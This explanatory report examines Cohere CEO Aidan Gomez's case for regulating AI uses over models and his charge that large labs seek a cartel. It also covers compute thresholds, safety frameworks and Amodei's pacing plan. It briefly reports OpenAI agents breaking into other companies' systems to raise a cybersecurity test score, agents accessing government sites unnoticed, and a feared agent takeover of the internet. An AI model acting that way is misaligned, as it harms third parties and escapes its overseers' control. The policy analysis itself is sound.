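# Aidan Gomez on AI regulation: rules for uses, and the risk that large labs write the rules

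## Who is Aidan Gomez, and what is the dispute over AI rules about?

Aidan Gomez is a Canadian computer scientist and the chief executive of Cohere, a Toronto company he co-founded in 2019. Cohere builds large language models (AI systems that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text) and sells them to businesses and governments. Since 2023, Gomez has argued publicly that governments should regulate mainly how AI is used. He is wary of rules on the models themselves, especially when the largest AI companies help write them.

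Gomez first became known for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He wrote it with seven colleagues while he was an intern at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. A transformer relates every word in a passage to every other word, using weights it learns in training, and processes all the words at once instead of one after another. That made it practical to train much larger models on much more text, and nearly all of today's language models descend from the design. Gomez was the youngest of the eight, according to Goldman (2024), in *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, then invited Gomez to join his Toronto lab, where Gomez met Nick Frosst. The two founded Cohere with Ivan Zhang. Gomez also sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian and is a commissioner of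 AI for Good, a United Nations programme, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*. His work on the transformer gives him real authority on how these systems work, but rather less on which institutions should police them.

### What Cohere sells

Cohere sells only enterprise AI, meaning AI for the internal work of companies and governments, and has stayed out of the consumer chatbot market. Its main products are the Command family of language models and North, a platform on which office staff hand tasks to a model. Customers can run either product on their own servers or in their own cloud accounts, whereas the chatbots most people know run on the provider's computers.

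In 2024 Gomez told Goldman that his competitors mostly charged by the token (a fragment of a word), at a price that included the cost of computing. A Cohere customer with a private deployment instead pays for its own computing and pays Cohere a fee on top. Gomez said this arrangement brought "much higher margins", though Cohere gave no figures to support that.

It also changes who is in control. At Davos, Gomez said that Cohere can neither see the data passing through its models nor switch the models off, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. He added that the company has no external dependencies "other than chips", though chips are a major dependency. This selling point is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign provider. In 2026 Cohere went further by releasing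 Command A+ as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Developers can use and modify it for free, according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an offender. Gomez says Cohere can do neither once a bank has installed its model. A law that required the bank to monitor how people use the model would therefore suit Cohere's business far better than one that required the developer to do it.

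Cohere's customers are mostly large institutions. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that it had 300 customers in October 2026, including Bell Canada, the Japanese technology firm Fujitsu, and the banks RBC and TD. Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion in a funding round, and it completed the first part that month at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* put the last valuation of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, at C$1.4 trillion, about forty times Cohere's.

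In early 2024 Cohere's revenue was running at about $35 million a year, a source told Goldman, while Anthropic was projecting more than $850 million by the end of that year. Cohere's annual recurring revenue has since grown to $240 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Even so, Goldman writes in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (2026) that Cohere "has struggled to keep pace" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frosst presents the company's low spending as a strength, and told BetaKit that Cohere had spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors.

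### The Aleph Alpha deal

In April 2026 Cohere announced that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that many had once seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI. According to the wire report by Mukherjee and Pasquini, Aleph Alpha had by then stopped developing large general-purpose models and turned to specialised applications for businesses. They also cited terms published by the newspaper Handelsblatt, under which Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's would get 10%. The two firms called the deal a merger, but an anonymous source in BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, which seems closer to the truth given that split. The same source said Cohere would stay under majority Canadian control.

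Acquiring Aleph Alpha gives Cohere software, money and a European base. *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum Group, singles out PhariaAI, Aleph Alpha's system for building and running AI applications on an organisation's own infrastructure. According to the assessment, Cohere had good models but had relied on the big cloud companies or its customers to supply the rest. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets and a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million to Cohere's funding round and has its own cloud business.

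Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the final agreement on 16 September 2026. Riehl (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, with Aleph Alpha executives as chief operating officer and chief research officer. Regulators still had to approve the deal, which the companies expected to close later in the year, but no report of a closing had appeared by early December. Aleph Alpha was still releasing products under its own name in October, when it published Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry (dpa-AFX, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). It is safest to treat the two as separate companies with a signed agreement.

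### Rules on models, rules on uses, and capture

Gomez has joined a debate about whether the law should apply to AI models or to what people do with them, and about who should write the rules.

Model-level regulation means rules on building, testing or releasing an AI model, whatever people later use it for. Proposals for it usually cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes two that existed by August 2026. The White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them across the industry.

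Application-level regulation means rules on a particular use of AI, such as lending or diagnosis. The sector's existing regulator often enforces them.

Suppose a bank wants a language model to help decide who gets a loan. Under a model-level rule, the developer does most of the work, before the bank signs a contract. The developer might have to test whether the model can help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, write up the results, give outside testers access, guard the model against theft, and perhaps wait for permission to release it. The bank may get the model later, or not at all, and some laws may treat the bank as a developer too if it retrains the model heavily.

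An application-level rule reverses this by requiring the bank to show its supervisor that its lending decisions do not discriminate unlawfully. The bank may also have to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down, keep records, and ensure that staff can overrule the model. The rule affects the developer indirectly, because the bank will want documentation and test results before it buys. If the bank uses the same model to tidy up meeting notes, the lending rule does not apply.

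Each approach leaves something out. Passing a test for dangerous capabilities does not show that a model treats loan applicants fairly. A lending rule does not stop a criminal from using a model to write malicious code, because it applies only to lenders. A government can have both kinds of rule, as the European Union does in its AI Act. In practice, the argument is mostly about where the heaviest duties should fall and how much a developer should have to prove before anyone uses its model.

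Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A regulator that lacks expertise turns to the firms that have it, and those firms naturally describe what they already do as good practice. If the resulting standard is expensive to meet, the firms that helped write it can afford to comply, but a newcomer may not be able to. The rule then reduces competition, though it may also give the public some protection, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which of the two was its purpose.

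Gomez's complaint is that the largest labs could capture AI regulation. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over who writes them", he says in Cohere's September 2026 essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, where he calls those labs a would-be cartel. He has also dismissed the debate over whether AI could wipe out humanity.

### Cohere's commercial interest

Gomez runs a company that stands to gain if his views prevail.

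The plainest reason is cost. Much of the expense of complying with a model-level rule is fixed, because careful safety tests cost about the same whether the model earns a lot or a little. A hypothetical duty costing $20 million a year would take about 8% of annual revenue of $240 million, the figure in the Chinese report, but only 0.2% of revenue of $10 billion. The effect depends a great deal on how a legislature drafts the rule, however. Many proposals apply only above some threshold of computing power or spending, and a company that trains its models as cheaply as Frosst says might fall below it. Such a rule would burden Cohere's larger rivals but not Cohere. So Cohere has an interest in avoiding model-level duties that apply to it, but not necessarily in avoiding all such duties.

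Rules on uses apply first to banks, hospitals and ministries, and an institution that must answer to a regulator for its AI has a reason to want the system on its own premises. Cohere (2026), announcing its funding round, described itself as "a leading provider of sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments", so some regulation of its customers is probably good for its sales.

Distrust of American providers also helps Cohere's sales. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models to comply with a US export control order. Within days Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, reported a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses that wanted to diversify their suppliers, and many more from governments (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). Pineau gave no count, and enquiries may not lead to contracts. Her claim is easier to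 believe because Augure, a smaller Toronto company, reported a similar surge.

The Canadian government also became an investor in Cohere in October 2026, agreeing to put in up to $1.14 billion, according to the Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada. Gomez urges governments to build or buy AI outside the United States. That policy would bring his company customers, and one government that might adopt it is now an investor in Cohere.

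None of this shows that Gomez is wrong. Whether costly rules shut out small developers depends on the rules and the developers, not on who raises the point. Having a motive doesn't make him insincere either. He may have built a company around his beliefs instead of fitting his beliefs to the company, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise allows that the big labs may be sincere when they call for slowing frontier development, though a slowdown would also be useful to them. Gomez emphasizes the labs' self-interest, but it doesn't refute their position any more than Cohere's interest refutes his.

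A speaker's stake in the outcome affects how much to take on trust. Pineau's claim of "huge" inbound interest rests on the seller's word, so it deserves some skepticism. Gomez's shareholding hardly matters when he argues from the history of credit-rating agencies, because anyone can look that history up. Selective omission is a harder problem. A speaker with a stake can say only true things and still leave out whatever helps the other side, so it is worth asking which facts Gomez had no reason to mention in each of his arguments.

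### The main statements, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Gomez says the UK's work on AI regulation impresses him most, in Axios' *What they're saying* (2023).
- Undated: he discusses the legal and regulatory issues around AI on Law Bytes, the podcast of Michael Geist.
- 17 June 2026: Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, tells the G7 governments to choose between sovereign AI and "digital serfdom".
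- 23 June 2026: he argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- 13 September 2026: he publishes his essay on who should write the rules, on the website of Cohere.
- 16 September 2026: announcing the Aleph Alpha agreement in Montréal, he promises to bring "Canadian-German values" to AI, as Riehl reports.
- 29 October 2026: the three co-founders publish a joint post on who gets to build frontier AI, which Dina cites.

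## Why does he favour rules on uses of AI over rules on models?

The longest early account of this preference comes from the company, not from Gomez personally. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) is a four-page statement dated 22 October 2023. Cohere wrote it for one of the forums on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding in Washington. The forum's subject was innovation, and much of the statement concerns who gets government contracts. Cohere recommended that US policymakers:

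- buy AI for federal agencies from a wider range of suppliers, especially newer companies
- run pilot programmes that encourage public bodies to adopt newer companies' products, and make those bodies disclose how their purchases support a diverse market
- offer tax credits or similar incentives to businesses that buy from newer suppliers
- take a "sector-specific, principles-based approach" to AI policy, with duties that focus on performance, vary with scale and don't prescribe particular technology
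- fund research on near-term risks
- support joint work between universities and company labs, possibly with a national policy on computing for open science
- foster standard methods for assessing the risks of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on)
- steer research and incentive programmes towards technical fixes for problems such as toxic or invented output

Cohere gave sector-specific policy one line and didn't explain what it would involve. But its item on foundation models left open a rule on models rather than uses. Cohere wrote that regulatory agencies might eventually have a role in "formally evaluating model quality" as part of oversight or enforcement, though it thought the field was too immature for that in 2023.

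Gomez had been more direct a month earlier, when Axios asked him what regulation would help Cohere most. He had just signed the White House's voluntary commitments. He wanted guidelines on the safeguards "required for particular use cases", and gave medicine and law as examples. He said such guidelines would make Cohere and its customers more comfortable going ahead.

In the same interview he distinguished enterprise AI from consumer AI. He said members of the public may not understand the technology properly, while organisations that already use AI have some expertise but need protection, above all against leaks of their data. Axios summarised this as a need for different rules, but Gomez himself said only that the two groups face different problems. The distinction also leaves out people who are not the customer in either market, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds into a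 model. A rule against data leaks won't help her if the model ranks her unfairly.

By September 2024 he was making a commercial case for regulation. Emery reports in *TRANSFORM Recap* that, at an event run by BSA, a trade association for software companies, Gomez said businesses were "very worried about the lack of clarity" over how they could use AI and needed regulation to tell them. This is plausible, since a compliance department that can't tell whether a tool is legal will often reject it, but Emery gives no figures for how many customers hold back for this reason. A ban would also make the law clear, so Gomez presumably wants rules that are clear and let customers buy.

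Gomez does not rule out duties on models in any of these remarks; the explicit objections come from his company, Cohere. Replying in March 2025 to a White House request for ideas on an AI action plan, Cohere (2025) opposed "blanket licensing or certification requirements for AI models" and asked for performance standards instead of approval before sale. It wanted existing agencies to hold the main authority in their own sectors, and to clarify how current law applies to AI before writing new rules. It said government AI safety institutes should develop test methods and advise those agencies, but not regulate.

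Cohere accepts testing of models, and in places asks for it, but objects to requiring permission to release them. Gomez's own statements are consistent with this position but less specific.

### The reasoning behind it

The first claim is that harm depends on use. In its February 2025 safety framework, Cohere (2025) rates the likelihood of a discriminatory outcome as high when a model summarises CVs for a hiring manager. It rates the likelihood of someone using a model to write malware as low, because companies control what their staff do with company systems. Cohere adds that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

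If that is right, regulators who know a field are well placed to judge the harm AI could do in it. A health regulator knows what a wrong dose does to a patient, and a bank supervisor knows what unlawful lending looks like. Cohere made roughly this case in its 2025 filing, and suggested that agencies could work with industry on standards such as those against discrimination in lending. But a regulator who understands lending may not understand language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's non-profit research lab, Cohere For AI, noted a severe shortage of government staff with technical experience of AI. This shortage is a problem for a sectoral approach, because a dozen agencies would each need such people, while a single regulator of models could make do with one team.

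The remaining claim is that a developer cannot foresee every use. This is close to literally true of Cohere's private deployments, where the company tells customers that monitoring is their responsibility. Customers also change the models they buy. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A developer's safety tests apply to the model it shipped, which may not be the model the customer runs.

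### One model in three jobs

Suppose a developer licenses the same model to three customers. A bank uses it to summarise documents in loan files, a clinic uses it to advise patients, and a software company uses it to search its own code for flaws.

| Use | Who answers for what under application-level rules | Who answers for what under model-level rules |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising bank documents | The bank answers to its supervisor if a bad summary leads to an unlawful refusal | The developer answers for testing the model and documenting its errors before release |
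| Advising patients | The clinic answers to the health regulator for the advice, and may need a doctor to check it | The developer answers for testing medical accuracy, without knowing who will read the replies |
| Searching code for flaws | The software company answers for fixing what it finds and protecting the details until then | The developer answers for measuring how well the model can attack systems, and for limiting access if the danger is too great |

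For the bank and the clinic, rules on uses matter more than rules on models. No test in the developer's lab can establish whether a doctor will read a chatbot's reply before the patient acts on it. Gomez said in June 2023 that chatbots should not give medical advice "without a doctor's oversight" (Fortune, 2023).

The software company is a harder case, because its own use is harmless and the danger comes from other people with the same model. A hacker who uses the model to attack a hospital's network breaks the criminal law, which is also a rule on use. But punishment mostly comes after the damage, and only if the police can find the hacker, who may be in another country.

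### Harris's objection

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, described this problem in general terms to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which has too many uses to count, and called regulating such a system one use at a time a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He was referring only to the more extreme risks. He wanted application-level rules for the others, and thought the two kinds of regulation complemented each other.

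Harris and Cohere both start from the fact that nobody can list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model. Cohere takes this as a reason to put the main duties on whoever deploys the model. Harris replies, in effect, that regulators can't foresee the uses either.

The whac-a-mole argument seems the weaker part of his case. A bank supervisor doesn't need a list of every way a bank might use a model, because lending law applies whatever tool the bank picks. New uses inside a regulated sector mostly fall under existing rules, but uses that have no supervisor are a problem.

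Software flaws are a good test of this, and Gomez has conceded a lot on them. In his September 2026 essay for Cohere, he wrote that the capabilities that find flaws in your code can find them in someone else's, and that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". This describes what models can do, whoever uses them. If he is right, much of the harm will come from people whom no sector regulator supervises, which makes the developer the obvious party to regulate before anything goes wrong. On this risk, Harris has the stronger argument.

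A 2026 incident shows a different gap. OpenAI confirmed that its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the company had not noticed. No bank or clinic had deployed the agents, so a rule aimed at deployers in regulated sectors would have held nobody responsible. The incident is weaker evidence about the discovery of flaws, since getting into a website doesn't necessarily require finding a new flaw.

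In 2026 the White House began deciding, without a clear set of rules, who could have access to dangerous AI capabilities, according to *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. If officials will step in anyway once a model looks dangerous enough, Gomez's opposition to model-level rules may just leave those decisions to their discretion, which is hardly better for a smaller company.

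Gomez could answer that defenders need these models at least as much as attackers do, and that holding one back leaves the bank with unrepaired code. That's a fair point about how to design a model-level rule, but a much weaker argument against having one. A legislature could, for instance, let defenders have a powerful model some weeks before everyone else.

Open-weight models make this harder. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't withdraw it and may not know who has it, so a duty on the developer can't do much good after release. In 2023 Gomez told Axios that a lot of what bad actors could do with open-source models was "very real", although he thought much of the worry distracted from likelier problems such as phishing and misinformation. Cohere has since released Command A+ with open weights, and Frosst wrote that the company "will keep doing that", as BetaKit reported.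 Open weights give customers the control that Cohere promises them.

### Which models should a regulator test?

A law that requires testing for only some models has to define which ones. The usual criterion has been the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2023 US executive order set one at 10²⁶.

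Hooker argued in her 2024 paper that fixed lines like these would probably fail. Small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, a model from Cohere's lab with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods can make up for less computing power. Developers can also let a finished model run longer on each answer, which makes it more capable without adding to the computation counted in training. No government had explained why it picked 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

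Hooker still wanted regulators to scrutinise models, so her argument is not clear support for Gomez. She proposed a moving threshold, under which regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for particular dangers such as help with biological weapons, and look closely at the top 5 to 10%. If developers released 200 models in a year, regulators would look closely at 10 to 20. She liked this approach partly because it would cover some models already in use, almost none of which reached the fixed thresholds at the time.

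Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of the evidence for policymakers, repeats the suggestion of moving thresholds. It also lists things that a count of training compute misses, including the setting in which customers deploy a model. The second point is closer to what Gomez says.

Later work has supported much of Hooker's criticism. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that a model below the threshold might match one above it if it had enough computing power when it was used, though he doubted that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much. A threshold that accounted for this would have to depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself, which lends some support to Gomez's position. A fixed threshold may also cover far more models than its designers intended. Hooker expected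 the EU's threshold to affect only a handful of models at first, while Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would be above it by the end of 2028.

Compute thresholds still have defenders. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler called them imperfect but one of the key tools for regulating general-purpose AI, to be combined with others. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a practical argument that, whatever small models can do, the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. This seems right, within limits. Training compute is an easy way to find models that may need a closer look, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous any one of them is.

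### What Cohere tests

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Cohere and other developers promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Cohere (2025) linked its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework to those commitments when it announced the framework the following February. But the framework sets no thresholds for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, because Cohere considers research on those risks immature. The company says studies of biological risk look mainly at access to information and don't systematically compare language models with other tools such as the internet.

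Cohere concentrates instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its chief scientist has the final say on whether a model is ready, and the test is that the model shows no significant regressions from earlier versions. This is a sensible check on quality, but it has an obvious gap as a safety threshold, because a model that became much better at breaking into networks would still pass. It is hard to see how such a test fulfils the Seoul promise.

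*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, well below the median of 18%, and even Anthropic, which came first, scored only 34%. The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, not what they do. Companies also score higher if they define how much catastrophic risk they will tolerate, which Cohere deliberately doesn't do, so its low score partly reflects its disagreement with the criteria.

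These documents now have some legal force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and California can fine large frontier developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Cohere may be too small for the California law to apply.

Cohere called its framework a first version and promised updates, but it seems not to have published any. Its product line has changed since then. The framework's low rating for malware depends on employers controlling what their staff do, but Command A+ is available to people with no employer overseeing them.

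## Why does he say that fear could hand the rules to the largest labs?

In 2023 Gomez objected to fear of AI because it wasted people's time. That March, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Gomez told the Financial Times in June that the pause was "not plausibly implementable". He said that spending all our time on whether a superintelligent machine would wipe us out was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). He thought a takeover by such a machine was exceptionally improbable.

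He wanted people to look at more immediate problems, such as bot farms, whose automated accounts could repeat an opinion on social media until it looked like a consensus. He proposed that the big platforms verify that their users are human. Even then, he saw "real room for regulation". According to The Logic's *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal*, he wrote to his staff after the later power struggle at OpenAI, criticising effective altruism, a movement that reportedly played a part in the struggle.

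By September 2026 his charge was more serious. He now said that the largest labs were using fear to get control of the rules.

### What Amodei had proposed

A plan from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prompted Gomez's warning. The plan followed from an accident in mid-2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The breach led OpenAI to pause its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

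The dilemma in that headline is that two labs may both prefer that everyone slow down, but if only one does, the other takes its customers, so neither goes first. They could agree to slow down together, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way out. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

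1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this by itself and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
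3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models. But he wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support, so he asked for an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. He added that AI companies could and should work together voluntarily on standards while governments drew up regulation, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). He had already shown impatience with legislatures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello.

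### "A cartel by any other name"

Gomez answered the next day, in the essay on Cohere's website. He acknowledged that his company's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where failures can spread well beyond one user, and said he did not downplay the risks. But he objected to "a handful of select, market-dominant AI companies from Silicon Valley" defining safety standards for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology moves. He wrote that they were using fear, "under the pretext of protecting the public", to bend the competition rules in their favour.

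Fear matters to his argument because alarmed governments want to act quickly and may legally allow the largest labs to agree on standards among themselves. A company left out of those discussions must then follow the standards or explain to its customers why it doesn't. If the same labs also agree on the pace, they decide how much time everyone has to comply.

Gomez calls this a "cartel", a word he uses in the essay's subtitle and describes as "the accurate term". Other critics call it "regulatory capture". Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* applied that phrase to Amodei before the September essay, and compared the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market. Amodei noted that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also said the AI giants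 wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Regulatory capture involves a regulator that ends up serving the industry, but competitors can form a cartel just by agreeing to restrain themselves. Amodei's second step could draw both charges, because rivals would make the agreement and a government would permit it.

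"Cartel" is a fair description of the form of that agreement, because rivals would be limiting how fast they improve their products. It fits the conduct less well, since cartels usually hide, whereas Amodei published his proposal and wanted outsiders to check compliance. But Amodei also writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which helps Gomez's case a lot. A smaller competitor could reasonably read that as a plan for everyone to slow down and keep their current positions.

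The two men are closer on testing than the word "cartel" suggests. Gomez asks for "evidenced standards" in his subtitle, and he wants people to base rules on scientific evidence. Evaluators with full access to a lab would produce better evidence than most governments have now.

### The rating agencies and the car makers

Gomez supports the charge with two historical examples. In his account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules in 1975, so it designated three rating firms. It never published criteria by which another firm could qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds. Twenty-five years later, he writes, there were still only three firms, and they later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

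This is a good warning about Amodei's first step. If a government required every frontier lab to admit evaluators, and only two or three organisations qualified, those organisations would have a protected business. If the labs also paid them, they would have a reason not to offend the labs. But the comparison doesn't support Gomez's accusation. In his story, the evaluators failed while the regulator's rules kept competitors out. The banks did not write the rating standards together. The comparison instead supports publishing the criteria for outside evaluation, letting new evaluators qualify, and preventing labs from choosing or paying their own. Amodei could accept all of these conditions and keep his plan.

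In his other case, Gomez writes that car manufacturers lobbied in Europe in 1985 for the Motor Vehicle Block Exemption, which he calls a sweeping antitrust waiver. They argued that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who was qualified to sell and service them.

The car makers made a similar argument. They cited safety to ask for relief from competition law, and the relief gave them more control over other businesses. But by Gomez's description, they wanted power over dealers and repairers, who were further down their supply chain, while Amodei wants an understanding between direct competitors. The car precedent would fit better if Anthropic were asking to decide who may resell or retrain its models. Competition authorities are generally more suspicious of deals between rivals than of deals between a manufacturer and its dealers, so Amodei's request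 is more serious in this respect than the car makers' was.

Both stories also leave out Amodei's main concern, which is that competition in AI is itself a source of danger. Without the exemption, Europe would have had more competition among dealers and garages, which endangers few people. Amodei may be wrong about AI, but the history of car servicing can't show that he is.

### Toronto and Montréal

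Two days after the essay, Gomez made the same argument at an investment summit in Toronto. An Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before, saying that people in the industry feared AI would kill everyone, and other executives had then issued their own warnings. Gomez told the audience that they should be alarmed whenever a chief executive asks for laws against cartels to be loosened in his own favour, L'Écho de Laval reported. He repeated that the risks were real, but he objected to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

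On 16 September, he returned to the subject of extinction at ALL IN, a large AI conference in Montréal. He said that people who give it a 10% chance are not reporting a mathematical result, and that such numbers mislead the public because they are only a "gut vibe check". He preferred to talk about cyber threats and models helping to develop bioweapons, which he called "real, tangible, measurable things", according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*.

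He is right that nobody has calculated the 10%, but the figure may still be useful, since people often have to act on rough judgements of probability without good data. His own view in 2023, that a takeover was exceptionally improbable, was also a rough judgement.

In 2023 he worried about bots and medical chatbots, which a government can mostly deal with through rules on uses. His newer examples, cyberattacks and bioweapons, are the standard reasons for testing frontier models before release. His remark also seems inconsistent with Cohere's decision not to set a threshold for biological risk in its safety framework. If that risk is now measurable, it is hard to see why the company shouldn't set one.

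### How narrow was the request?

Anthropic's side has a decent reply, which is that Amodei asked for something far short of letting a few companies dictate terms to the world. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, he wanted a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and thought that government mediation would help.

Anthropic can also point to its record. A post on X, archived by The Code, defends the company's proposals from the inside and says they are meant to slow the frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. It cites SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Cohere's reported recurring revenue is less than half that. The post adds that Anthropic has asked for stricter government tests for frontier models than for others, and that the kind of pacing it prefers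 would restrain only the very best models while others caught up.

That is a strong answer to the complaint that safety rules crush small firms, and Gomez ought to address it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who writes the rules, because a company can be exempt from a standard and still have had no say in it. A bank might also ask Cohere to meet the frontier labs' standard even though the law doesn't require it. The post is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's line about commercial advantage. If only the leaders slow down, their rivals catch up, and the leaders lose some of their advantage. Perhaps Amodei meant their advantage over one another, or over China. If the post describes the plan correctly, Cohere would probably gain from it.

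The proposal changed in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing at the frontier. A legislature would write these rules, and Cohere could lobby it like anyone else. Anthropic would still have shaped the first draft, and it has far more money for lobbying, so the risk of capture remains. Even so, Gomez's essay is a much stronger argument against the September plan than against this one.

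The word "narrow" is disputable, however. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out, so the administration was making much the same accusation as Gomez. The companies may have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public, or Law360 may have described the same request less favorably.

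The administration has not been consistent about self-regulation. On 29 September, at a White House lunch, Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen, it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Even so, letting the largest companies supervise themselves with the president's approval is arguably closer to what Gomez feared than the plan he was attacking.

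### Do the labs need a waiver at all?

Lawyers who have written on this disagree less than the headlines suggest, because "coordination" covers two quite different activities.

The first is sharing safety work, such as test methods or incident reports. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E thinks the labs have more freedom to do this than the debate implies, and that several existing legal routes offer some protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage labs from joint testing, even when it would clearly do good. Both can be right, since a cautious legal department may forbid something that a court would allow.

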